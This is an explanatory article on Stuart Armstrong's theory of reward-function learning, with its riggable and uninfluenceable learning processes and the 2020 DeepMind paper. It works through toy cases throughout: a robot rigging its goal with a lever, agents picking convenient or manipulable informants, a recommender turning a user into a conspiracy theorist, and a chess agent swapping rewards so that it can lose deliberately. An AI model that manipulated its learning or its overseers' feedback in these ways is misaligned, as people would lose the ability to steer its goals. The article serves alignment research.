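# Stuart Armstrong's formal theory of reward-function learning and the incentive to manipulate it

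## The first 2018 post: scoring plans while the goal is still being learned

Reward-function learning is a machine-learning approach in which an artificial agent learns from data both what to maximise and how to maximise it. It grew out of reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives numerical rewards, and adjusts its behaviour to collect as much reward as it can. Someone has to write the rule that assigns those rewards, which is hard to do well because agents often find easy, unintended ways to score highly. Reward-function learning instead lets the agent learn the rule from human answers, demonstrations or corrections. Most systems learn the rule first and optimise for it afterwards. If an agent does both at once, its actions can affect what it learns, and it may then get more reward by steering its learning towards a goal that is easy to satisfy.

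Stuart Armstrong, a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, had worked on this problem for several years before setting out a general account in two posts on the forum LessWrong in April 2018. *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online* (Armstrong, Leike and colleagues, 2020), a conference paper, later presented the account with theorems and experiments. The first post addresses the preliminary question of how to score a plan when the agent does not yet know which standard will apply to it.

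Armstrong's simplest illustration of the problem dates from 3 May 2018, nine days after that post. A bot guards the private sections of an internet forum. It earns reward for admitting users who have the right to enter, and it tests for that right by checking whether they know a password. While the bot can only check what people type, its job is almost mindless. If the programmers also let it ask users for the password, nothing goes wrong, because who knows the password is a fact about the users that asking doesn't change. But if they let it send any message, it can earn the most reward by telling every user the password and admitting them all.

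Knowing a password was always a poor stand-in for having permission, but it worked well enough until the bot could write freely to people. The reward rule stayed the same throughout. Before, the bot was finding out whether users knew the password, and now it could tell them the password itself.

Armstrong contrasts two agents that settle doubts about what is right by consulting a list. One can only read its list, while the other can also write on it. Asking a programmer is like consulting the writable list, because a person's answer depends on how they are asked. *Motivated Value Selection for Artificial Agents* (Armstrong, 2015) had already described how a capable agent might try to influence the answer by choosing whom to ask, waiting until they are tired, asking leading questions, and, in extreme cases, using bribes or threats. A list that a weak agent can only read may become writable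 as the agent gains abilities, and designers can easily miss the change.

### The cooking and washing robot

To make the contrast exact, Armstrong imagines a household robot that can specialise in cooking or washing. Its owner has switched it on without telling it which. The robot moves north, south, east or west on a grid of six squares, starting on the central one. Two uncooked pizzas are one square to the north, and a splatter of mud is one square to the south. A lever marked "wash" is one square to the west, and a lever marked "cook" is two squares to the east, beyond an empty square. Entering the northern square cooks both pizzas, entering the southern square washes away the mud, and entering a lever's square pulls that lever. Walking into a wall switches the robot off and ends the episode.

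A *history* is the sequence of the robot's actions and observations so far. After k steps, the history is h_k. The complete history of an n-step episode is h_n, and its first i steps are h_n^i. A *policy*, π, is a rule that gives the next action, or the probability of each possible action, after any history. The *environment*, μ, is the rule that gives the next observation after a history and an action.

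In the robot's house, every move has one possible result and the robot can see everything. The robot can be in 36 situations (six positions, times three possible numbers of uncooked pizzas, times mud or no mud), and a 37th stands for "episode over". The theory also covers more complicated environments. *Reward/value learning for reinforcement learning* (Armstrong, 2017) had set it up for partially observable Markov decision processes, a standard model in which the next state depends only on the present state and the agent's action. The agent does not see the state directly but receives observations that may reveal only part of it.

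A *reward function*, R, assigns a number to each history. The robot's total under R is the sum of the numbers for its history after one step, after two steps, and so on to the end of the episode. Armstrong gives the robot two candidate reward functions. The cooking function, R_c, gives 1/2 for each pizza cooked, and the washing function, R_w, gives 1/2 for washing the mud. Both subtract 1/20 for every active turn, meaning a turn after which the episode is still running, so there is no penalty for the final bump into a wall. A robot sure that its job was cooking would go north and stop, for a total of 1 − 1/20 = 0.95, while one sure that its job was washing would go south and stop, for a total of 0.45.

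The robot is not sure which reward function is correct, so it needs a *learning process*, ρ, which is a rule that assigns probabilities to the reward functions given a history. The robot's rule is based on the levers. If it last pulled "cook", R_c has probability 1; if it last pulled "wash", R_w has probability 1; if it has touched neither lever, each function has probability 1/2. Armstrong writes the learning process as ρ(R; π, h), with the policy π as an extra input. He includes the policy for a Bayesian reason. An agent whose policy is to walk to the "cook" lever can already predict what it will come to believe, so arguably it should believe it now. The lever rule depends only on the history.

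Armstrong concedes that pulling a lever hardly feels like learning, since the robot is choosing its goal. In *Reward function learning*, Armstrong (2018) calls such a process riggable because the robot's choice of actions changes the reward function it expects to end up with. The example is deliberately bad. It makes the robot's power over its own goal obvious, so differences between scoring rules are easy to see.

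### The value function

A *value function*, V, gives the expected total reward of following a policy from a given history onward. For an agent that is still learning its reward function, Armstrong proposes this one:

V(h_k, π) = Σ over h_n of P(h_n | h_k, π, μ) × [ Σ over R of ρ(R; π, h_n) × ( Σ for i = 1 to n of R(h_n^i) ) ]

The first factor, P(h_n | h_k, π, μ), is the probability that the complete history will be h_n, given what has happened so far, the policy and the environment. Summing over all complete histories makes V an average over possible futures. In the robot's house, a fixed plan has only one possible future, so this factor is 1 for that history and 0 for the rest.

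The second, ρ(R; π, h_n), is the probability that the learning process gives to the reward function R at the end of the episode. The innermost sum is the total reward under R for the whole episode, including the steps the agent had already taken when it computed V. To compute V, then, the agent imagines the finished episode and scores everything it did by what it would believe about its goal at that point.

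The structure was not new. Dewey's 2011 value learner, as *Value learners & wireheading* describes it, also weights each possible future by the beliefs about utility that would hold if that future happened. Armstrong used a similar sum in 2015, with possible worlds in place of histories. The 2017 post has almost exactly the same formula as the 2018 one, and when a reader asked how its formalism differed from an earlier paper's, Armstrong replied that it added nothing and that such formalisms were all pretty similar. The 2018 post adds an argument for the formula by showing that the obvious alternatives fail.

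First, here are the formula's scores for the robot's plans, which follow from the rewards and the lever rule. N, S, E and W stand for the four moves, and the last move in each plan is the bump into a wall.

| Plan | Moves | Goal at the end | Score under V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wash, pull "wash", stop | S, N, W, W | washing | 0.35 |
| Cook, stop | N, N | undecided | 0.45 |
| Cook, wash, stop | N, S, S, S | undecided | 0.60 |
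| Pull "cook", cook, stop | E, E, W, W, N, N | cooking | 0.75 |
| Cook, pull "cook", stop | N, S, E, E, E | cooking | 0.80 |

The best plan is to cook the pizzas, walk over to the "cook" lever, pull it and switch off. The two pizzas are worth 1/2 each and the four active turns subtract 4/20, so the plan scores 0.8. The trip to the lever gets no housework done. It takes three extra turns, which lowers the score by 0.15, but it raises the total value of the pizzas from 0.5 to 1 because the final beliefs no longer give half their weight to washing. Pulling the lever before cooking would lead to the same final beliefs, but the robot would need one more turn to walk back to the kitchen.

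This behaviour is odd but stable. Once the robot has cooked and returned to the centre, carrying on to the "cook" lever still gives a total of 0.8, against 0.6 for washing the mud and stopping. Armstrong and colleagues show more generally that maximising V amounts to maximising a single composite reward function, which scores each complete history by mixing the candidate functions in proportion to their probabilities at its end. Because the agent always scores complete histories the same way, it has no reason to change its plan partway through.

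### Counting only the reward still to come

The formula contains two choices that a designer might reasonably make differently: whose beliefs supply the weights (those at the end, those now, or those at each step), and where to start counting reward. It is natural to think that an agent deciding what to do next should ignore rewards it has already collected. In ordinary reinforcement learning it can, since past reward is the same whatever the agent does next. Starting the innermost sum at i = k + 1 instead of i = 1 gives what Armstrong calls the future-regarding value function. (The issue arises because this framework pays reward along the way; Armstrong and colleagues score only complete histories.)

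At the start of the episode there is no past, so the future-regarding robot scores plans as V does and sets out to cook, pull "cook" and stop, for 0.8. After N, S it is back in the centre with the pizzas done. Pulling "cook" would now change only how the pizzas count, and the robot ignores them because they are in the past. It can still wash the mud to the south and pull "wash", in either order, for a further 1/2 − 3/20 = 0.35. No other continuation offers more, so it drops its original plan.

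What happens next depends on whether the robot washes the mud or pulls the "wash" lever first. If it washes first, the "wash" lever too would then affect only the past, so the robot switches off without pulling it. It has cooked and washed with its goal still undecided, for a total of (1 + 1/2)/2 − 3/20 = 0.6. If it pulls the lever first, it does go on to wash the mud. Washing is then its only goal, and it has cleaned one splatter in five active turns, for a total of 1/2 − 5/20 = 0.25. Either way it does worse than the 0.8 it had planned for, even though nothing unexpected has happened in the house.

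A more cunning robot could foresee the conflict and prevent it. Pulling "cook" first and then cooking seems a safe way to get 0.75, but once the pizzas are done the mud is still there, and the later robot could gain another 0.3 by going to the "wash" lever and then washing. Armstrong's cunning version therefore washes the mud first, only to remove that incentive, then pulls "cook", walks back and cooks, for a total of 0.65. The plan takes seven active turns, including a step south and a step back that serve only to prevent the robot from changing course later.

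### Using present beliefs about the goal

Another modification keeps the full sum from i = 1 but weights the reward functions by the agent's current beliefs, replacing ρ(R; π, h_n) with ρ(R; π, h_k). Armstrong calls the result change-averse. A careful programmer may well make this mistake, since using one's current best estimate is normally sound.

To show the problem, Armstrong moves the levers into the work rooms, so that entering the kitchen also pulls "cook" and entering the muddy room also pulls "wash". The robot starts out undecided, so it scores its plans by giving cooking and washing equal weight. The best plan is to do both jobs and stop, for 0.6. But as soon as the robot enters the kitchen, its beliefs jump to R_c. Washing is now worthless to it, and it switches off at once. By its original standard, that episode is worth 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45. By its new standard the episode is worth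 0.95, so the robot is now content with the outcome. At the start, however, it would have given up as much as 0.6 − 0.45 = 0.15 to have someone disconnect the levers.

Armstrong had described the same fault in 2015, in an example called "naive Cake or Death". An agent is split 50–50 on whether cakes or deaths are valuable. It can make one cake or cause three deaths, and it can first ask which is right, in which case it will fully accept the answer. If it does not ask, it causes three deaths, worth 0.5 × 3 = 1.5 under its current beliefs. If it asks, it is equally likely to bake one cake, worth 0.5 under those beliefs, or cause three deaths, worth 1.5. The average is 1, so it does not ask. The error is that the agent counts the cake at half its value even when it has learnt that only cakes matter. If it instead scored each outcome using the beliefs it would hold after asking, asking would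 score 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 3 = 2, and it would ask.

The future-regarding and change-averse rules are both inconsistent over time, so an agent maximising either one will want its future self to stop doing so. Combining the two changes does not help, and the example with the levers in the work rooms goes wrong in the same way.

### Using the beliefs held at each step

The remaining variant scores each step using the agent's beliefs at that step, replacing ρ(R; π, h_n) with ρ(R; π, h_n^i). With the levers back in their original places, one of the best plans is to pull "cook", cook the pizzas for the full reward of 1, pull "wash", wash the mud for the full 1/2, and then stop. This takes nine active turns, so the plan scores 1.5 − 9/20 = 1.05. (Armstrong's post gives the turn cost as 7/20, but its total of 1.05 requires 9/20.) Washing first and cooking second scores the same.

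This rule is consistent, for much the same reason as V. At each step, the probabilities and candidate functions combine into a single number that depends only on the history up to that step, which makes the rule an ordinary reward function. Past rewards are fixed under it, so it does not matter whether the sum starts at 1 or at k + 1.

Armstrong still rejects this rule. An agent following it adopts whichever goal is convenient, collects the reward and switches to another, so Armstrong calls it "volatile". Under V, the same cook-then-wash trip would score only 0.05, because the robot ends with washing as its goal and nine turns counted against it. Both rules are consistent, so consistency can't decide between them. The case against the volatile agent rests on what people mean by learning a goal. Armstrong simply appeals to the reader's sense that a learning agent, whatever else it is, does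 not keep resetting its own goal before each job. That seems right, though it is a judgement about purpose and no theorem supports it.

Later work suggests that the choice is harder when there may be no single correct goal to learn. In *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) model an AI system serving a person whose preferences really change, partly because of the system's actions. Among the objectives they compare, "real-time reward" scores each moment by the person's preferences at that moment, much as the volatile rule does. "Initial reward" scores everything by the preferences at the start, and "final reward" scores everything by the preferences at the end, as V does.

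The main example is a recommender system that can turn a user, Bob, into a conspiracy theorist. Bob rates the first conspiracy recommendation at −100, but once converted he rates each further one at +100. Under real-time reward, the system gains by converting him in any episode longer than two steps. Under final reward, it gains even in a one-step episode, because only the converted Bob's opinion counts. Under initial reward, the system will not convert Bob if he starts out unconverted. If he starts out as a conspiracy theorist, it will keep him one and convert him back if he drifts away.

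Initial reward is close to the change-averse rule, but Carroll and colleagues fix the standard once, at the start, whereas Armstrong's robot replaces it at every step with one based on its current beliefs. Fixing the standard removes the inconsistency but prevents any learning.

The two accounts appear to disagree about final reward. Armstrong calls V the correct value function, while Carroll and colleagues expect final reward to leave a system even freer to influence people than real-time reward does. Much of the conflict goes away once one asks whether the final beliefs are about something fixed. If the right goal is fixed and the agent gathers evidence about it, its last beliefs are its best-informed ones, and it makes sense to grade the whole episode by them. But the system created Bob's final preferences, so they are not better evidence of anything. The same is true of the robot's belief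 in cooking after it has pulled the lever. The formula for V can therefore be right and still produce bad behaviour when the agent controls the learning process that feeds it.

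## The second 2018 post: rigging and influence

The lever robot's mistakes all come from ρ, the rule that turns its history into beliefs about its goal. In the second post, *Reward function learning*, Armstrong therefore keeps the value function V and asks what conditions ρ must meet for V to produce sensible behaviour. He starts with three things that can go wrong when ρ can be any rule.

One of them concerns training. Many reinforcement-learning programs improve step by step. Q-learning, a standard method, estimates how good each action is in each situation and corrects the estimate after every action, using the reward just received and the estimated value of the next situation. This works only if the reward is right when it arrives. When the lever robot cooks the pizzas on its first turn, it still gives cooking and washing equal weight, so it records a reward of 1/2 − 1/20 = 0.45. If it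 later pulls "cook", that same turn will be worth 1 − 1/20 = 0.95 under V, and Q-learning will have used the wrong number. The robot would need a Monte Carlo method, which waits until the episode ends and judges every action by the final total.

The robot also acts purely to justify what it has already done, because it goes to the lever only to make the finished pizzas count for more.

Most seriously, the robot may choose a plan that is sure to do worse than another under every reward function it is considering. Its favourite plan is an example:

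| Plan | Total if the goal is cooking | Total if the goal is washing | Score under V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cook, stop | 0.95 | −0.05 | 0.45 |
| Cook, pull "cook", stop | 0.80 | −0.20 | 0.80 |

Walking to the lever lowers the total by 0.15 whichever goal is right, so someone unsure whether they had been hired to cook or to wash would have no reason to do it. The robot does it because V is calculated differently for the two plans, using the cooking total alone for the longer plan and the average of both columns for the shorter one.

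The words "sure to" matter because a good learner will sometimes pick a plan that is worse on average under every candidate reward function. *Why we want unbiased learning processes* (Armstrong, 2018), a post from that February, describes an agent with two equally likely reward functions. It can do nothing and get 0 under both, or it can follow a plan that maximises whichever function turns out to be correct, which brings that one to 1 and the other to −2. Each function then averages 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × (−2) = −1/2, which is worse than doing nothing, but the plan always scores 1 on the correct function. A good learner has no such reason to pick a plan that is worse under every candidate whatever happens.

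### Conservation of expected evidence

To tell learning from lever-pulling, Armstrong borrows a rule from probability theory. The writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky named it in *Conservation of Expected Evidence* (2007): the average of one's possible future beliefs must equal one's present belief. For a hypothesis H and a piece of evidence E that may or may not turn up,

P(H) = P(H | E) × P(E) + P(H | not E) × P(not E)

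The left side is the present belief in H. The right side averages the two beliefs one might hold later, each weighted by its probability. If seeing E would raise one's confidence, failing to see it must lower it. Yudkowsky's example of breaking this rule is the witch trials that the priest Friedrich Spee described in 1631, where either a wicked or a virtuous life counted as proof of a woman's guilt. An honest investigator can't devise a plan that they should expect, on average, to raise their confidence in a favoured theory.

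*Learning and manipulating learning* (Armstrong, 2020), a post introducing the conference paper, applies this to a tossed coin whose result the agent has not seen. One reward function is correct if the coin landed heads, and another is correct if it landed tails. If the agent looks, it is equally likely to become certain of either function, so its average future belief in the "heads" function is 1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 0 = 1/2. If it ignores the coin, its belief stays at 1/2, so looking makes the agent more certain without changing its average future belief.

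If the agent picks up the coin and sets it to heads, its belief in the "heads" function goes from 1/2 to 1. This isn't learning, because the agent could have predicted the change before acting. It is easy to mistake for learning because the coin does show heads, so the final belief is accurate.

### The definition of unriggable

Armstrong calls a learning process *Bayesian* if it obeys this rule at every point in the episode. For every partial history h_k, policy π and reward function R,

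ρ(R; π, h_k) = Σ over h_n of P(h_n | h_k, π, ξ) × ρ(R; π, h_n)

Here ξ is the prior, the agent's initial probabilities over the environments it might be in. The right side is the probability that the agent should expect to assign to R at the end of the episode. A process is *independent of policy* if ρ depends only on the history, so two agents with the same history but different plans hold the same beliefs. An *unriggable* process is both Bayesian and independent of policy.

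The lever process can be Bayesian or independent of policy, but not both. In the first post's definition, the robot's belief in cooking starts at 1/2 whatever it plans to do. This makes the process independent of policy, but a robot on its way to the "cook" lever knows that its belief will rise to 1, which breaks the Bayesian rule. The process becomes Bayesian if the starting belief depends on the plan: 1 for a robot that will finish with "cook", 0 for one that will finish with "wash", and 1/2 for one that will touch neither lever. It is then no longer independent of policy, because the three plans require different starting beliefs.

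The repair would not change the robot's behaviour either, because V depends only on the beliefs attached to complete histories, and those are the same in both versions. The robot would still walk to the lever, but it would be certain from the start that its job was to cook.

### Why an unriggable process removes the three flaws

The "volatile" rule from the first post scores each step by the beliefs held at that step. Armstrong's main result in the second post is that if the learning process is unriggable, V differs from this rule only by a constant that the agent's future actions can't affect.

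To see why, take one reward function R and one step i, and suppose the agent has reached h_k. In V, that step contributes

Σ over h_n of P(h_n | h_k, π, ξ) × ρ(R; h_n) × R(h_n^i)

Suppose first that step i is still to come. Sort the complete histories into groups that share their first i steps, and call that shared beginning h_i. Within a group the reward R(h_i) is the same number throughout, so it can be taken outside the sum. What remains inside is the average final belief in R, starting from h_i. By the Bayesian rule, this is just ρ(R; h_i), the belief held at step i. The contribution becomes

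Σ over h_i of P(h_i | h_k, π, ξ) × ρ(R; h_i) × R(h_i)

and the volatile rule adds exactly the same amount for that step.

If step i is already past, its reward is a known number. V multiplies that number by the average final belief, which equals the present belief ρ(R; h_k), while the volatile rule multiplies it by the belief the agent held at step i. These beliefs may well differ, but the history determines both, and because ρ does not depend on the policy, the agent's plans cannot change the difference. At the start of the episode there are no past steps, so the two scores are equal.

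A walk through the house illustrates this. Suppose that instead of the "cook" lever there is the robot's owner, who is equally likely to tell it to cook or to wash. The robot cooks the pizzas, goes to the owner, asks which job to do, and stops, which takes four active turns. Under V, it ends with 0.8 if the owner says "cook" and −0.2 if the owner says "wash", an average of 0.3. Under the volatile rule, the pizzas are worth 1/2 when the robot cooks them and the four turns subtract 0.2, so it always gets 0.3, the same as the average under V. With the lever back in place, the same walk scores 0.8 under V and still 0.3 under the volatile rule. The extra 0.5 is what the robot gains by rigging.

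The volatile rule is an ordinary reward function that gives a reward at each step. An agent with an unriggable learning process can therefore use Q-learning, because each reward is correct on average when the agent receives it. Past rewards are fixed, so the agent gains nothing by trying to justify them.

Armstrong and colleagues show that an agent with an unriggable learning process never chooses a plan sure to be worse under every reward function. If plan A is sure to beat plan B under every candidate, then each reward function has a threshold below anything A might score and above anything B might score. Because the process is unriggable, the average of these thresholds, weighted by the agent's final belief in each function, is the same for both plans. A must score above this average and B below it, so V prefers A. The argument fails for the lever robot only because its two plans lead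 to different final weights.

### Asking the owner, and asking an infant

Armstrong's example of an unriggable process is the house with the owner in it. The first time the robot enters the owner's square, it learns whether the owner wants it to cook or wash. The owner's preference is already settled, but the robot doesn't know it. Before asking, the robot assigns probability 1/2 to the owner wanting it to cook. Afterwards, that probability is 1 or 0 with equal chance, whichever route the robot took.

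In the plan Armstrong intended to be best, the robot goes two squares east, asks, comes back and does the job. That takes five active turns, so the robot gets 0.75 if told to cook and 0.25 if told to wash, an average of 0.5. But with the rewards from the first post, it can do better by not asking. Cooking the pizzas, washing the mud and stopping takes three active turns and scores (1 + 1/2)/2 − 3/20 = 0.6. The robot gets full credit for the job its owner wanted, and the other job takes only a little extra time.

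Asking pays here only if doing the unwanted job costs something. The following amendment is not in Armstrong's post: let each reward function subtract 1/2 if the robot does the other job. Doing both unasked then falls to 0.1, and the best the robot can do without asking is to cook and stop, for 0.2. Asking the owner still gives 0.5. (Any penalty above 0.1 is enough to make asking the best plan.)

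The next example needs the same amendment, because its learning process meets the definition of unriggable and still goes wrong. An adult with a real opinion about cooking and washing stands two steps east, where the owner was, and an infant who answers at random sits one step west. The robot gives equal probability to the four combinations of answers. Its learning process uses the first answer either of them gives and discards any later ones.

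This process is independent of policy, since only the answers in the history matter. It is also Bayesian. Before any answer the belief is 1/2. Whoever the robot asks, it is equally likely to hear "cook" or "wash", so the average belief afterwards is still 1/2, and after that it never moves. But the infant is nearer:

| Plan | First post's rewards | With the penalty of 1/2 |
|---|---|---|
| Do both jobs unasked | 0.60 | 0.10 |
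| Cook unasked, stop | 0.45 | 0.20 |
| Ask the adult, do the job named | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Ask the infant, do the job named | 0.60 | 0.60 |

On the original rewards, asking the infant is worth as much as doing both jobs without asking. With the penalty, asking the infant is the single best plan, because going to the infant and back takes two fewer turns than going to the adult and back. The robot has picked the most convenient source of certainty, without pushing its beliefs towards the easier job. It would do just as well by tossing a coin on the spot and obeying the result. Judged by what the adult wants, with the penalty included, the infant plan is worth −0.025 on average, less than cooking without asking anyone.

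### Learning a fact about the environment

The infant example is also fragile, because the process is unriggable only because the robot happens to be equally ignorant about both people. Suppose the robot learns in advance that the adult will say "cook", but still knows nothing about the infant. If its starting belief in cooking is 1/2, visiting the adult will predictably raise it to 1. If its starting belief is 1, visiting the infant will lower it to 1/2 on average. Either way the process becomes riggable, although neither the house nor the rule for accepting answers has changed.

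Armstrong wanted a condition that would still hold after such discoveries, so he treated everything the robot doesn't know as already settled. He could then describe an episode of limited length as taking place in one of several fully predictable environments, where the robot is unsure only which one it is in. The house with the infant has four possible environments, one for each pair of answers. As the robot's history h grows, it updates P(μ | h), the probability that it is in environment μ.

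A learning process is *uninfluenceable* if some rule η assigns probabilities to reward functions given the environment, such that for every history

ρ(R; h) = Σ over μ of P(μ | h) × η(R; μ)

Each environment therefore has a correct goal (or fixed odds over goals), and the robot is unsure of its goal only insofar as it is unsure which environment it is in. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the robot's probabilities for the environments obey conservation of expected evidence under any policy, and η only combines them using fixed weights.

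Accepting the first answer does not fit this form. Armstrong and colleagues prove this for an equivalent case, and the same proof works here. Suppose that in one environment the infant will say "cook" and the adult will say "wash". A robot that asks the infant and hears "cook" becomes certain of cooking while this environment is still possible, so η must give cooking probability 1 there. Likewise, a robot that asks the adult and hears "wash" becomes certain of washing while the same environment is still possible, so η would also have to give washing probability 1 there, which is a contradiction.

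The rule "do what the adult would say" is easy to express in this form: η gives cooking probability 1 in the two environments where the adult will say "cook", and washing probability 1 in the other two. The infant's answer now leaves the robot's belief at 1/2, because it carries no information about the adult. With the penalty in place, the robot's best plan is to walk past the infant, who is more convenient to ask, and ask the adult.

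Armstrong had worked out versions of both conditions by 2017. He first called a riggable process "biased", but changed the term because "bias" already had too many meanings. *Uninfluenceable learning agents* (Armstrong, 2017) defined the stronger condition in terms of dependence on the environment's initial state, either in the environment as given or in an equivalent description of it.

### Warnings about both conditions

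Armstrong acknowledges that these conditions are hard to meet. Human feedback is generally influenceable and riggable, because what people say depends on what the agent does. He says the same of most designs for approval-directed agents, which choose the actions they expect a human overseer to approve of.

Armstrong explains in a comment under *Reward function learning* why more careful questioning won't solve this. When an AI asks someone about their preferences, the AI learns about the person, the person learns about themselves, and the person also forms new preferences. Armstrong thinks this last effect is essential, since human preferences are too contradictory and incomplete to use as they are. But it is also how an AI could manipulate people, and he knows of no clear line between manipulating someone and helping them make up their mind. He would accept a little rigging in exchange for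 other benefits, and suggests research on how to measure and limit it.

A well-intentioned design can also be riggable. In *Learning and manipulating learning*, an AI must ask two guards, one truthful and one a liar, whether humans prefer cake or death. A careful procedure would be to work out which guard is truthful and, once sure, ask that guard and accept the answer. But if the AI suspects that the truthful guard will say "cake" and death is easier to provide, it can rig the process by avoiding becoming sure, or by first taking control of the guard and forcing it to say "death". A second procedure, asking a random guard immediately and accepting the answer, counts as proper learning for Armstrong, though it sounds foolish. The answer "cake" rules out two of the four possibilities, leaving a truthful guard and humans who prefer cake, or a lying guard and humans who prefer death. The AI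 has learnt a real fact, but if it asked the liar, acting on the answer will give people the wrong thing.

An uninfluenceable process can be just as bad. Examples include a process whose output never changes, "ask the infant" (provided the infant's answer is the only one that counts), and "find out what the adult wants and do the opposite". In each case the agent's goal depends on a fact it can't alter, but the designer has chosen the wrong fact or connected it to the wrong goal. The definition allows this because it doesn't restrict which reward function η assigns to which environment.

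A reader of the 2020 post raised a related problem. Suppose the agent is certain from the start that its reward function measures how much its human teacher smiles. Its beliefs about the reward function never change, so the learning process is uninfluenceable, but the agent still has an incentive to inject the teacher with a drug that causes smiling. The reader concluded that the condition needs further constraints to deserve its name. The condition does protect the agent's beliefs about its goal, as it was defined to do. The drug doesn't change those beliefs, because it acts on the teacher, whom the definition treats as part of the environment.

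## The 2020 paper: theorems, experiments and a counterfactual repair

Armstrong wrote the 2020 conference paper with Jan Leike, Laurent Orseau and Shane Legg, researchers at the AI company DeepMind. They prove how the two conditions are related, work out what can go wrong when a learning process does not meet them, and propose a way to make any process uninfluenceable. Their running example is a child choosing a career.

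The child is unsure whether its reward function is R_B, which rewards becoming a banker, or R_D, which rewards becoming a doctor. Its only action is to ask either its mother or its father. The parent answers "banker" or "doctor", and the child accepts the answer as final. Reward is easier to earn in banking, so R_B gives a reward of 10 and R_D gives 1, whichever parent the child asks.

### One rule for learning, three sets of beliefs

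The four possible environments are BB, BD, DB and DD, where the first letter is the mother's answer and the second is the father's. The child always uses the same learning rule, but whether that rule is riggable depends on the prior, which is what the child believes about its parents before it asks.

Suppose the parents are sure to agree, and BB and DD each have probability 1/2. The process is then uninfluenceable, because the right career is already settled (R_B in BB and R_D in DD) and asking either parent reveals it.

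If all four environments are equally likely, the process is unriggable, because the child has the same chance of hearing "banker" from either parent. But it is influenceable, like the household robot's rule of accepting the first answer from an adult or an infant, because in BD and DB the goal depends on which parent the child asks.

If the child knows that it is in BD, the process is riggable. It picks its career by picking a parent.

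A short calculation covers all of these cases. The probability of hearing "banker" is P(BB) + P(BD) from the mother and P(BB) + P(DB) from the father. Since R_B pays 9 more than R_D, asking the mother instead of the father changes the child's expected reward by

9 × [P(BD) − P(DB)]

This is 9 when BD is certain and 0 under the other two priors. The process is unriggable whenever BD and DB are equally likely, but uninfluenceable only when both are impossible.

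### Averaging reward functions

The 2018 definition of unriggable tracked the probability of each reward function separately. Armstrong and colleagues track only the average. In their paper a reward function assigns one number to each complete history, so it is possible to add and average reward functions history by history. The expected reward function after a complete history is

e(h_n) = Σ over R of P(R | h_n, ρ) × R

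A learning process is unriggable if, for every partial history h_k, the sum

Σ over h_n of P(h_n | h_k, π, ξ) × e(h_n)

is the same for every policy π. When the four pairs of answers are equally likely, this sum is 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D whichever parent the child asks.

By this standard, an agent evenly split between two reward functions is equivalent to one certain of their half-and-half mixture. Armstrong (2020) explains in *Probabilities, weights, sums* that if an agent will learn nothing more about its reward function, a probability of 1/2 on a function leads to the same behaviour as a weight of 1/2 on it. Unlike probabilities, weights can be negative or greater than 1, so an even split between 1.5R_1 − 0.5R_2 and 1.5R_2 − 0.5R_1 has the same average as an even split between R_1 and R_2.

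An agent still has a lot of room to manipulate the learning process when the average is fixed. In the paper's example, a coin toss decides which side an agent will play in a chess game. On heads it plays white, and its reward function gives 1 if white wins. On tails it plays black, and its reward function gives 1 if white doesn't win. Before the toss, the agent may swap the two reward functions without changing which side it will play. Each function has probability 1/2 with or without the swap, so the process is unriggable. After a swap, however, the agent earns its reward as white by failing to win and as black by losing. Losing a chess game on purpose is much easier than winning one, so the agent swaps the functions and then loses deliberately.

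In a comment under *Comparing reward learning/reward tampering formalisms* (Armstrong, 2020), Ryan Carey guessed that, in statistical terms, an unriggable process is like a treatment whose effects average out to zero, while an uninfluenceable process is like a treatment that has no effect on anyone. The chess player's swap is like the first treatment, because it changes the player's goal every time, but in opposite directions for heads and tails.

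### How close the two conditions are

Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, because the agent's beliefs about environments obey conservation of expected evidence. Theorem 4 is a partial converse. For any unriggable process, Armstrong and colleagues construct an uninfluenceable one with the same expected reward function after every complete history. This may require changing the set of environments, but the agent's probabilities for its next observation stay the same. Because the expected reward functions match, V is also the same, and so are the optimal policies.

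In the case with four equally likely pairs of answers, the child's expected reward function before asking is 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D. Hearing "banker" from either parent would change this by 1/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, and hearing "doctor" would change it by the opposite amount. The construction gives each environment the starting function plus the changes for both parents' answers, although the child will hear only one.

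| Environment | Reward function assigned | What it pays |
|---|---|---|
| BB | 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D | 14.5 |
| BD or DB | 1/2 R_B + 1/2 R_D | 5.5 |
| DD | 3/2 R_D − 1/2 R_B | −3.5 |

If the mother says "banker", BB and BD are equally likely. Their functions average to R_B, and the rewards of 14.5 and 5.5 average to 10. The father's unheard answer makes no difference on average, because it is equally likely to raise or lower the total by the same amount. The general proof, which covers episodes of any length, adds up the changes for every action the agent might have taken. The changes for the actions it didn't take average to zero because the original process was unriggable.

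These invented rewards weaken the claim that the two conditions are nearly equivalent. Nobody in the example wants 3/2 R_B − 1/2 R_D, which gives banking too much weight and counts success in medicine as a loss. Other assignments would work equally well, according to the paper, such as 2R_B for BB, 2R_D for DD and zero for the other two environments. The rewards therefore average out correctly without showing any hidden fact about which career is right.

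The counterfactual repair sometimes also needs invented environments. Suppose both parents write down their answers, the child chooses a parent, and then it sees both answers but obeys only the parent it chose. A child that sees BD now knows exactly which environment it is in, but the goal still depends on its choice, so no function assigned to BD can work. Armstrong and colleagues solve this by adding twelve impossible environments, in which the child's choice changes what its parents have *already written*. All sixteen environments get equal probability, and the impossible ones balance out so that the child's observations are as likely as before. Theorem 4 requires a large enough set of environments, and *Learning and manipulating learning* acknowledges that this set may have to include impossible ones.

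The theorem also does not prevent the chess player's trick. The chess player's learning process has an uninfluenceable counterpart with the same V, so an agent using the counterpart would still swap the functions and lose on purpose. Applied to this game, the construction assigns an equal mixture of the two reward functions to any environment where the coin lands the same way regardless of the swap, and that mixture gives a reward of 1/2 whoever wins. The incentive to lose comes only from environments where swapping changes how the coin lands.

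### The diary and the ghost

In 2021 Armstrong argued that the fragility of the infant example is typical of processes that are unriggable but influenceable. Suppose all four pairs of answers are equally likely, and the child then finds its mother's diary, which shows that she will say "banker". Asking the mother is now worth 10, while asking the father is worth (10 + 1)/2 = 5.5, so the child gains 4.5 by asking the mother instead of the father.

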